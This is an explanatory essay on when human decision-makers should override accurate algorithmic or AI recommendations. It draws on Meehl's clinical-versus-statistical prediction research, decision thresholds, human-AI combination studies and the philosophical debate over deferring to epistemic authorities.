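# When humans should override accurate algorithmic recommendations

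## What it means to override an accurate recommendation

Formulas, scoring systems and machine-learning models now recommend decisions on parole, hospital admission, hiring, child protection and shop orders. Some of these systems are accurate, meaning they are right more often than their users would be alone on the same kind of case. The user often still makes the final decision. Users override the system when they have seen its recommendation and decide otherwise, and it is hard to say when they have good reason to.

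The study of this question goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who published a book in 1954 comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of the twenty or so studies he could find. In 1957 he discussed the exceptions in *When shall we use our heads instead of the formula?*, a paper in the *Journal of Counseling Psychology*. It contains two cases that still shape discussion of the subject.

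In one example, a sociologist has an equation that predicts who goes to the cinema, and it gives a certain professor a 90% chance of going tonight. Then the professor breaks his leg, and nobody would stick with the 90% estimate. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, retold the story with a probability of 84% and a professor in a hip cast. They explained that people who build prediction systems leave out facts like the cast because they are so rare. A broken-leg fact is rare and checkable, lies outside the system's inputs, and nearly determines the outcome.

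The other case is harder. A formula gives a patient, a veteran named Jones, a 75% chance of responding to therapy. The staff raise doubts about him, and the doubts concern matters outside the formula's inputs. But nobody can point to anything like a plaster cast. The doubts might be worth a great deal or nothing, and the clinic has to decide whether to treat him. (Meehl's own advice was to depart from the formula very seldom unless the situation is as clear as a broken leg.)

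### Right on average, right about Jones

Accuracy is measured over many cases, so an accurate system can still be wrong about Jones. The 75% figure already allows for that, because about twenty-five of every hundred patients with his inputs will not respond. Pointing out that the formula could be mistaken this time therefore adds nothing, but a reason to think that Jones is one of the twenty-five would be new information.

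This reading of the 75% assumes that the formula is calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the usual meaning, which is that about one in ten patients given a 10% risk should have the condition or develop it later. They distinguish four levels of strictness. The loosest compares only the average prediction with the overall rate of the event. The strictest, which they regard as utopian, requires the prediction to match the observed proportion for every possible combination of the predictors.

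Calibration means that a formula's numbers can serve as frequencies, but even the strictest level covers only the predictors in the model. A perfectly calibrated formula would still give Jones 75% whatever else the staff had found out about him. A formula that gave every patient the clinic's overall success rate would also be calibrated in the ordinary sense, but the staff couldn't use it to tell which patients are likely to do well.

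Averages still bear on individual cases, so the 75% is a reason to treat Jones. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose between two revolvers. One has five live rounds and one empty chamber, and the other has one live round and five empty chambers. Although he will pull the trigger only once, he would be foolish not to care which revolver he picks.

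The 90% can be correct for the professor even though the chance of his going is close to zero, because a probability of this kind belongs to a class of cases, and one person falls into many classes. Grove and Meehl use the example of Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. An actuary would start with the figure for white men aged 75. Meehl's damaged heart valve raises it. It falls because he isn't overweight, walks five miles a day and has given up smoking, then rises again because he has a thickened left ventricle. Each figure is the correct frequency for its class. In the cinema case, 90% is correct for professors who match this one on the equation's inputs, and something near zero is correct for those who match him and are also in a cast. If a friend had to decide whether to buy the professor's ticket in advance, buying it would be the correct recommendation given the equation's inputs,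 but it would be a waste of money.

Using the narrowest class that fits the person can be unreliable, because narrow classes contain few cases and their frequencies are unstable. The professor's case doesn't require a count of how many people in hip casts go to the cinema, since everyone knows how a hip cast limits movement. But for Jones, nobody has counted how patients with the same score fare when the staff have these particular doubts, and we can't infer it from common knowledge.

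### What the person has and the system lacks

Shared information is what both the system and the person can use. Private information is what the person knows or perceives but the system does not receive. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, note that the clinician's information and the model's may be entirely separate, identical or partly overlapping, or one may include all of the other. In most of the studies they reviewed, the clinician had all of the model's data, and in some cases more. They found no study in which the clinician had only part of the model's data.

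What a disagreement means depends on how the person's information relates to the formula's. If both use the same information, the disagreement is about how to weigh it. The staff's doubts about Jones matter because they seem to add new information. But if the staff infer from missed appointments that Jones lacks motivation, and the formula already counts those appointments, their doubt adds nothing new.

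Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) point out in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* that algorithms often predict better than people even though people often have more information. They suggest a way to test whether a person has information that an algorithm lacks. A physician is asked which of several patients with identical chest X-rays have a collapsed lung. No algorithm that uses only the X-ray can tell these patients apart, so if the physician can do so better than chance, the physician has information that the X-ray does not contain.

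Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, tested this on emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which combines nine items such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups with identical values on all nine items. On average, within these groups, the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still tracked which patients had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The researchers call this result suggestive because most of the groups held only a handful of patients. When they grouped patients by score alone, which gives larger groups but a weaker test, the doctors' decisions remained informative at most values of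 the score.

Yet the same doctors made the right decision for 55% of patients, while a rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 was right for 60%. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes an expert who observes both the algorithm's inputs, X, and additional information, U, that the algorithm doesn't receive. The expert's predictions can be poor overall and still convey something about U.

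### From a probability to a decision

The 55% accuracy figure is a little unfair to the doctors, because they weren't trying to be right as often as possible. They treated missing a patient who needed admission as much worse than admitting one who didn't, so they admitted 86% of patients when about 42% turned out to need it, and caught 99% of those who did.

The decision threshold is the probability at which acting becomes better than not acting, given the costs of each kind of error. For Jones, let M be the loss from turning away a patient who would have responded, and W the loss from a wasted course of therapy. If p is the chance that he responds, turning him away has an expected loss of p × M, and treating him has an expected loss of (1 − p) × W. Treatment is better when

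p > W / (M + W).

The threshold is 50% if the two losses are equal, and 25% if turning away a good candidate is three times as bad as wasting a course.

A doubt can therefore be sound without justifying an override. Suppose the threshold for treatment is 50% and the staff's doubts ought to lower Jones's probability from 75% to 60%. They are right to be less hopeful, but they should still treat him. The broken leg example is so convincing partly because the probability falls from 90% to almost zero, below any threshold people are likely to use.

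The threshold can also separate the more accurate rule from the better one. US and international guidelines regard patients with a Glasgow-Blatchford Score of 0 or 1 as safe to send home. Alur and colleagues found that a much higher cut-off, admitting only patients who score above 7, gave the most correct decisions:

| Rule | Correct decisions | Share of patients with a bad outcome whom the rule admits | Share of other patients whom the rule sends home |
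|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Among a thousand patients, about 420 of whom will have a bad outcome, raising the cut-off from 1 to 7 avoids roughly 296 unnecessary admissions but sends home about 105 more patients who needed to stay. So the "more accurate" rule is better only if sending home such a patient is less than about three times as bad as admitting someone needlessly. Most doctors would presumably say it is far worse than that.

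The nine inputs and each patient's number are the same in the last two rows. A recommendation to admit or discharge therefore combines an estimate with somebody's chosen view of which mistakes matter. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, a 2026 review of tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, criticizes researchers for often conflating the two. Calibration concerns whether a predicted probability matches the observed frequency. Where to put the cut point for a scan or an operation is a separate choice.

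### Four grounds for departing

A recommendation can thus go wrong in what goes into it, in the step from inputs to estimate, or in the step from estimate to action. This leaves a person with four possible grounds for an override:

- A missing fact: the person knows something checkable that is not among the inputs and that changes the probability, as the broken leg does.
- A cue that the person cannot put into words: a doctor senses that a patient is sicker than the chart suggests and cannot fully say what gives that impression.
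- A different aim: the person accepts the estimate but weighs the errors differently from whoever set the threshold, or cares about an outcome that the system does not predict.
- A fault in the system: the estimate itself is off for cases like this one, for instance because the developers built the model where the disease was much more common.

The staff's doubts about Jones could rest on any of these. One of them may know that he is moving to another city next month. Another may have felt uneasy after talking with him. A third may think the place should go to someone in greater need, and a fourth may have noticed that the formula comes from a clinic with quite different patients. In a meeting, they all tend to say "I don't think the formula is right about Jones". A phone call could confirm the move, but to show that the formula fails at this clinic, someone has to compare its predictions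 with the results of many patients.

An error in the risk estimate is easy to confuse with a disagreement about the treatment threshold, since either can lead to too much treatment. Van Calster and colleagues describe two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease that ranked patients almost equally well. At a threshold of 20%, one selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and the other selected 206. The second model overestimated risk, so patients it scored at 20% had a lower actual risk. A doctor who departs from its recommendation for that reason may still agree that treatment should start at 20%.

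Many real disagreements rest on none of the four grounds. Grove and Meehl suspect that when a clinician disagrees with a formula, the clinician has usually only given the same facts poorer weights and applied those weights inconsistently from one patient to the next. To the clinician, this can feel much like having noticed something the formula leaves out.

### Why "use both" does not settle it

People often advise using both judgment and formula because they complement each other, but a decision-maker cannot follow both when they recommend opposite actions. Grove and Meehl accept the advice for building and improving a system, since clinicians can suggest new inputs and statistics can correct clinicians. In their example of a conflict, an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school, while the admissions committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that he will do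 poorly, and the school cannot both admit him and reject him.

Averaging the two predictions can produce a usable sales forecast, but a school must still either admit or reject the applicant. If the equation gives him an 80% chance and the committee gives him 40%, the average is 60%. He gets in if the school admits anyone above 50%, as the equation recommended, but is rejected if it requires 70%, as the committee wanted. Averaging is also a formula. It gives the committee's prediction half the weight, and someone should be able to explain why it deserves half rather than a tenth.

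Sometimes the clinic can take a middle course, such as offering Jones a month's trial of therapy or waiting for another interview. That can be the best choice, but it has its own drawbacks, such as leaving Jones untreated during the wait, and it has to be better than either saying yes or saying no now. Once the clinic has to say yes or no, it will follow either the formula or the staff, so the staff need some idea of which is more often right when they disagree.

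## How strong the case for following the system is

When a person and a system disagree about a case, the first thing to consider is how well each has done on earlier cases. Psychologists have compared human judgment with formulas since the 1920s, and in nearly all of these comparisons the formula did at least as well as the person.

In his 1957 paper Meehl counted 27 studies that compared clinicians with formulas. The formulas predicted better in 17, the two methods tied in ten, and the clinicians won none. (His book had credited clinicians with one win, but Grove and Meehl explain that the study's statistics were inflated and that it was really a tie.)

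Many of the formulas were crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting which men would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they made no clear prediction for many men. In 1941 Wittman made a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, choosing the weights by judgment. According to figures that Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the right one of five outcome categories, and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The comparison probably favoured the staff, since staff later decided at a meeting how well each patient had done.

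*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared clinicians with formulas. A study counted as favouring one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. Sixty-four studies favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and eight favoured the clinician. The eight had no field or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to clinicians having had more data. Experience and years of training made little difference to how clinicians fared against the formulas.

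Almost half of these studies found the formula and human judgment about equally accurate. Grove and Meehl would use the formula in those cases too, because it is usually cheaper, but someone who already has both opinions has no reason to prefer the formula's. Following the system should therefore be the default only when it has a record of greater accuracy on the kind of case at hand.

### Who wins a disagreement

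*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a comparison between human judges and a formula, psychologist Lewis Goldberg's Goldberg Rule. Both used 861 psychiatric patients' profiles on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, to predict whether each patient's diagnosis was psychosis or neurosis. The rule adds the scores on three of the questionnaire's scales, subtracts the scores on two others and predicts psychosis if the result is 45 or more. It was right 70% of the time, while the judges averaged 62%.

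These two percentages imply a minimum for how often the rule is right when it and a typical judge disagree. Per hundred profiles, the rule gets eight more right than the judge, so among their disagreements it must be right eight more times than it is wrong. The rule is wrong on only 30 profiles in total, so the lowest possible share is 38 of 68 disagreements, or 56%. If the two disagreed on only 20 profiles, the rule would be right on 14 of them, or 70%.

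So a judge who disagrees with the rule and knows nothing else about which of them is right should go with the rule. But 56% would be a weak reason to do so, and a modest difference in how bad the two errors are could outweigh it.

### Why extra information did not close the gap

Clinicians often object that they have more information than the formula uses, and in most of the 136 studies they did. Sarbin (1943) compared college counselors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counselors had both, along with an interviewer's notes, a personality inventory, further tests and an eight-page form that covered hobbies, siblings and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed the student themselves. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women but less accurate for men, for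 whom the equation accounted for 8% more of the variation in grades.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that giving clinicians additional information often did nothing to narrow the gap in accuracy between them and statistical methods. Grove, Zald and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to those methods when the data included a clinical interview.

A new fact improves a prediction only if the person gives it roughly the right weight. A counselor who meets a lively, articulate student may raise the predicted grade too much, and so rely less on the test score and school record, which predict grades better. The counselor may also do this for one student but not the next. These errors can outweigh the benefit of the new fact. The decisions of the doctors who treated bleeding in the gut contained information that the score lacked, but were still right less often than a simple cut-off.

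However, most of the extra information in these studies was routine information that researchers or staff collected for every student or patient, and much of it was only weakly related to the outcome. Suppose one of Sarbin's counselors had learned that a student was about to leave college to look after a parent. The counselor would have been right to ignore the equation, but one such success among hundreds of predictions would hardly have changed the average. The record is therefore strong evidence against relying on impressions from interviews, but very weak evidence against overriding the equation because of a rare, decisive fact such as a broken leg.

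### Two recent contests

Meehl's formulas chose among a few fixed outcomes, but some newer systems also gather the evidence. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Several AI "doctors" propose, debate and check diagnoses before the system answers. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%.

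The gap between the system and the generalists is large, although generalists were a fairly weak comparison group. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) relays the objection that specialists or teams of doctors would handle such difficult cases in a real hospital. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. A generalist facing a similar case would still have good reason to start from the system's diagnosis.

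Professional forecasters and the best bots are now about equally good at forecasting public events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from a lead of 20 points in spring 2025. When a professional disagrees with the bots, the tie gives no reason to favor either forecast by default, and a default based on the 2025 results would already be out of date.

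### When people could override

All the comparisons so far have been between people and machines working separately. But a bail judge with a risk score, or a radiologist with an AI's reading of the scan, sees the recommendation before deciding. In principle, they could do better than a person or the system alone by following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Researchers tried this with the Goldberg Rule by showing some judges the rule's answer for each profile and letting them use it as they wished. These judges improved a little, but each would have done better by always following the rule. Leli and Filskov ran a similar test in 1984 with clinicians diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. The table also includes two newer experiments, in which people classified hotel reviews and photographs of birds with an AI's help.

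| Task | People alone | System alone | People who saw the system's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 62% | 70% | Below 70% |
| Brain dysfunction, less experienced clinicians | 63% | 83% | 68% |
| Brain dysfunction, experienced clinicians | 58% | 83% | 75% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the first four rows, people did better when they saw the system's answer, but they would have done better still by copying it. When the experienced clinicians overrode the rule, they changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones more often than the reverse, for a net loss of eight correct diagnoses per hundred patients.

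The review and bird examples come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so this is mostly evidence about people who could override the AI. Differences are given in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

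That second average covers two very different situations. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, which is the relevant case for users of an accurate system, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

The bird and review tasks make a good comparison because the AI was right 73% of the time on both, and the experiments used the same design and drew participants from the same pool. People corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per hundred bird photographs, but on the reviews they overturned more correct answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That seems plausible, though people may also have done well on the birds because they and the AI found different photographs difficult.

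These experiments may somewhat understate how well people do with a system they use every day. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and participants never learned which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback. In those conditions, the human and the system together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero.

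The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This result is promising, but the evidence is thin because only 24 measurements had both explanations and feedback. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them could account for the gap. Many workplaces also give feedback late or for only some cases. Still, a user who has seen hundreds of outcomes and learned where a system fails has better grounds for overriding it than a volunteer on the 30th trial of an experiment.

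The same team repeated the comparison for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, and the team checked samples of their work. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements also included the AI working alone, and in those the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Almost none of these studies were in the earlier set, so it is reassuring that the results agree. The newer figure is less relevant to overrides, though, because it also covers tasks in which people and AI wrote something together or divided the work.

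### Less room as systems improve

Suppose a decision has two options and both kinds of error cost the same. A person overrides a share s of the system's recommendations, and the system was wrong in a share r of those. Each override of a wrong recommendation adds a correct decision, and each override of a right one removes one, so accuracy changes by

s × r − s × (1 − r) = s × (2r − 1).

Overriding helps only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases a person overrides. If the system is wrong 30% of the time, it will be wrong in about 30% of cases overridden at random, and the person needs to be somewhat good at spotting its errors to get past 50%. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, the person has to find cases in which errors are more than 25 times as common as usual. The largest possible gain in accuracy also falls, from 30 percentage points to two.

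Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* describes freestyle chess, in which players may consult computer programs during a game. Two American amateurs won the first freestyle tournament in 2005, and for some years teams of people and programs beat programs alone. The best human partners were typically about as strong as a good club player and overruled the program only a handful of times per game. Some grandmasters did badly because they were confident enough to overrule it too often.

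Meanwhile the programs kept improving. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 in 2014 was the highest any person had reached, while the best programs were rated around 3300. Under the standard rating formula, he would be expected to score about 8% of the points in a match against one of them. Behavioral Scientist already suggested that the gap between the best teams and the best programs was closing, if it had not already closed, and programs have become stronger since then. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. That fits the idea that people have little left to add, although strong programs also draw most of their games against each other.

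Chess is unusual because the program sees the whole board, so a player who overrides it is claiming to have read the same position better. A medical system could make perfect use of a patient's chart and still lack the information that the patient has stopped taking the tablets. As a system gets better at using its inputs, more of its remaining errors come from missing information. Users then have less reason to override it when they merely disagree with its reading of the chart, but may still have good reason when they know something the chart leaves out. Designers can reduce that advantage by adding inputs.

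### Algorithm aversion

People often override more than their record justifies. One reason is algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In one experiment, participants used information such as undergraduate scores, work experience and interview quality to predict how well MBA students would do. After some practice questions, they could see that an algorithm's answers were generally much better than their own. Most then declined to use it for predictions that would earn them money if accurate. Participants who had not seen the algorithm's answers were more willing to use it.

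The psychologists suggested that people notice an algorithm's seemingly stupid mistakes more than their own familiar ones. Understandably, they then treat an expected mistake as new information, even though a figure like Jones's 75% already allows for some failures. Failures would count against the formula only if they were more frequent than predicted or clustered among patients of some recognizable kind.

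The MBA experiment is slightly different from overriding, because participants chose whose predictions would count for a whole series of questions. A doctor who generally follows a system and departs from it once a month may not be averse to it. People can also make the opposite mistake, and Vaccaro and colleagues cite studies in which people accepted an AI's suggestions without looking for further information. Algorithm aversion is therefore a good reason to check whether a doubt about Jones comes from something about Jones or from the memory of the formula's last failure, but we can't use it to determine whether the doubt is correct.

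### Did Meehl rig the contest?

In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) accepts that formulas win these comparisons but calls the contest "a rigged game". He says Meehl gave the clinician and the formula the same data, allowed only a small set of possible outcomes, and judged both by their average score. Recht argues that the formula wins almost by definition under those rules.

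He has a proof. Put everyone with the same data, x, into one group, and let q be the share of that group for whom the outcome happens. Under Meehl's rules everyone in the group must get the same prediction, p. If S(p, 1) is the score when the outcome happens and S(p, 0) the score when it doesn't, the group's average score is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The best prediction, p, depends only on q, a statistic giving the share of patients with the same inputs who respond. If the score is the squared error, where lower is better, the best p is q. If 75 of 100 patients with Jones's inputs respond, predicting 75% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.1875, while predicting 90% gives 0.21.

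The mathematics is right, but it describes the best possible rule in hindsight. Burgess simply counted favourable facts, and Wittman guessed her weights. The proof doesn't guarantee that such rough formulas will beat a psychiatrist, who can also estimate q.

The premise of equal data doesn't describe most of the 136 studies, in which clinicians had more data than the formula. Scoring by averages would reward them for useful private information. Suppose the staff have doubts about 40 of the hundred patients, of whom 20 respond, and no doubts about the other 60, of whom 55 respond. If the staff predicted 50% for the first group and 92% for the second, their average squared error would be about 0.146, well below the formula's 0.1875. Yet clinicians seldom won, even with more data. The scoring method didn't guarantee that result, so it is evidence about how people use information.

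The restriction to a few fixed outcomes also matters less now. Meehl thought open-ended questions required clinical expertise, but MAI-DxO chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, then gives a diagnosis.

Recht's argument about what the score leaves out is stronger. He points out that a doctor or a trial judge often considers benefits that no one has included in the evaluation. He also warns that formulas lose accuracy as populations change, and that people who defer to them too much can lose their own skill. These points don't make the clinicians' predictions any better. But Sarbin's equation predicted first-year grades, and a counselor considering whether a student would be happy at the college was trying to answer a different question.

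## Whether your own reasons still count

Given this record, one of Sarbin's counselors should usually start from the equation's prediction. But he has also formed his own opinion of the student, and he has to decide whether to set it aside completely or use it to adjust the prediction. Philosophers have argued about this choice for years, mostly with human experts in mind, and some now apply the arguments to AI.

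Some philosophers defend preemption, the view that a better judge's verdict replaces your own reasons. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Others hold the total evidence view, which treats the verdict as a strong reason to weigh along with your own.

Lackey (2018) rejects preemption, but explains it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver stops because the law requires it. She knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh these considerations. Likewise, a counselor who treats the equation as an authority still remembers how articulate the student was, but gives it no weight when predicting the grade. Baril notes in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, that Zagzebski also counts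 thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption comes from Raz. He imagines someone deciding whether to sell some shares, with advice from an expert who is right more often. The Goldberg Rule, which was right about 70% of psychiatric profiles when judges averaged 62%, can supply some numbers. Suppose that the rule and a typical judge make their mistakes independently. Then out of a hundred profiles, both are right on about 43 and both are wrong on 11. Only the rule is right on 27, and only the judge on 19. The argument then runs as follows:

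1. The judge makes up his own mind, looks at the rule's answer and gives it some extra weight.
2. On the 54 profiles where they agree, the extra weight changes nothing.
3. On the other 46, it is sometimes enough to change his mind. Say he switches on half of them. Where he switches, he is right as often as the rule is in these disagreements, about 59% of the time. Where he doesn't, he is right only 41% of the time.
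4. He ends up with 66 correct answers, which is better than his own 62 but worse than the rule's 70. He gets to 70 only by switching every time.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only about 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the sequence.

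Step 3 is where the argument is vulnerable, because it assumes that the judge is no better than usual on the profiles where he holds out. Suppose he held out on only ten profiles, the ones he was surest about, and was right on seven of them. He would score 74. Lackey objects along these lines that you could do better than the authority by following it except when you are certain, or know, that it is wrong. (Raz does say that his argument applies only if no other relevant information is available.)

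Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that laypeople can rarely know that an expert is wrong. They are often certain of it, but their certainty may come from how little they know about the subject.

The experiments with human judges mostly support Hexsel. Experienced clinicians who overrode the rule for brain dysfunction lost more correct diagnoses than they gained, though they presumably felt fairly sure. But the people who classified bird photographs beat the AI, so Lackey's policy can work for some people on some tasks. Hexsel also deliberately limits the defense to a layperson facing an expert, and a physician with twenty years of practice isn't a layperson when she looks at a risk score.

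Arnon Keren accepts preemption but thinks the track-record argument fails for beliefs. He points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that a believer has a third option, suspending judgment.

 

If the judge and the rule answered only the 54 profiles on which they agree, they would be wrong on 11, or about 20%, compared with the rule's usual 30%. A clinic can use this approach when it has time to order another test. It doesn't help an investor, because not deciding about the shares means keeping them, and it doesn't help the staff once they have to treat Jones or turn him away.

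### Counting the same evidence twice

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann have a better argument for preemption, which doesn't depend on track records in the same way. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein denied that any two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein knew about everyday experience too and was much better at working out what it shows. If Sara adjusts his conclusion to allow for her experience, she counts that experience twice and moves away from what she herself regards as the better judgment.

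Grundmann compares this to seeing widgets that look red and then learning that a red light is shining on them. The widgets still look red, but their appearance is no longer evidence of their color, however vivid it is.

The argument applies only if Sara has no reason to think that she holds relevant evidence Einstein lacked, that he was relying on reasons from outside physics, or that the same evidence could reasonably support more than one answer. Hexsel's version has a similar exception for evidence that the authority ignored.

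Lackey replies that you can agree with an authority without discarding your own reasons, by giving its view so much weight that it always outweighs them. Hexsel accepts that this may work for a yes-or-no belief but argues that it fails for a probability. Suppose the formula gives Jones 75% and a doctor thinks 40%. If she gives her own view a weight of 1%, she ends up at 74.65%, and she can match the formula only by giving her own view no weight.

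Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, would let the number move. He compares weighing opinions to working out a student's final grade. Maria, an expert, is 80% confident of something, and he would say 90% on the same evidence. If her opinion should count twice as much as his, the answer is (80 + 80 + 90) / 3, or about 83%. He would give his own reasoning no weight only if he were certain that he had no idea what he was doing. (He also allows that it may not be worth thinking a question through if an expert already has, but he regards that as a practical matter.)

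Whether 83% improves on 80% depends on how well Maria has used the evidence. If she has used it perfectly, any change to her figure makes it worse. If she has made errors and his are different, averaging their figures can cancel out some of the errors.

Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), also argues that preemption gives problematic results when you and the authority already believe the same thing, because you are supposed to stop relying on your own reason for the belief even if it was good. He prefers a "Socratic" approach, in which authorities also help you see how your own reasons fit together. Katherine Dormandy has raised a related objection. Grundmann replies that relying on the expert is still safer, since a layperson can reach the right answer by accident or by bad reasoning.

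Lackey worries that someone who has ignored her own evidence for years will have little to fall back on if the authority turns out to be a fraud. This is a good reason for a doctor to keep examining patients and forming her own opinions, but not to let those opinions change today's estimate if the system has already used all the evidence they are based on.

### Absurd and dishonest verdicts

Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes you 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says you can then stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey answers that the advice seems absurd only because of everything else you know, so you must have weighed it against your other evidence after all.

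Grundmann agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's reply doesn't work. He argues instead that an expert's verdict replaces only those of your reasons that fall within the expert's field. You can still use the fact that you have never heard of anyone taking 4,000 pills an hour, which suggests that other doctors would disagree. He accepts that a patient in an isolated community, with no such knowledge, might rationally believe the physician. That is hard to accept, and it seems more natural to conclude that this physician hasn't weighed the evidence competently.

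But he is right that a strong feeling of absurdity is a poor guide. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another that has no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet about 85% of people in the studies he cites don't switch.

Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) describes a doctor who sexually assaults a patient and tells her that it is a standard procedure. If his word replaces her own reasons, she seems required to believe him. Hexsel replies that the patient can reason that he would say this whether or not it was true, so his saying it is no evidence for it. This reasoning takes no medical knowledge, so preemption doesn't stop her from using it.

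The same reasoning applies to honest systems that lack a relevant fact. Meehl's equation would give the professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema whether or not he had broken his leg, so the 90% is no evidence that his leg is fine. It gives a friend who has seen the cast no reason to doubt that the leg is broken.

### Lange's conditions for AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the total evidence view to AI systems that are reliably better than their users. He thinks preemption is riskier with AI than with human experts. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered their reasons, and it often gives an answer without explaining it or showing any hesitation. On his account, users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

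- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Although Lange rejects preemption, his default is close to Grundmann's position. A user who meets none of the four conditions defers, and under the third condition, users can count their own disagreement only if they are about as reliable as the system.

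The fourth condition is very easy to meet. Sarbin's counselors had interviewed every student, so they always had information that the equation lacked, yet their predictions were no better. We can reasonably read the condition as permission to weigh the new reason, which may turn out to matter very little. Lange suggests either weighing it against the system's conclusion or giving it to the system and asking for a new assessment. The second option is useful when the system can process the fact, but repeating that you disagree gives it no new information.

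His worry about what a system has considered also applies more to some systems than others. Anyone can read the nine items in the Glasgow-Blatchford Score and see that the patient's medication isn't among them, which is more than most patients can find out about their doctor's reasoning. It is much harder to tell what a large model has taken from a hundred pages of notes.

### Whether a machine can be an authority

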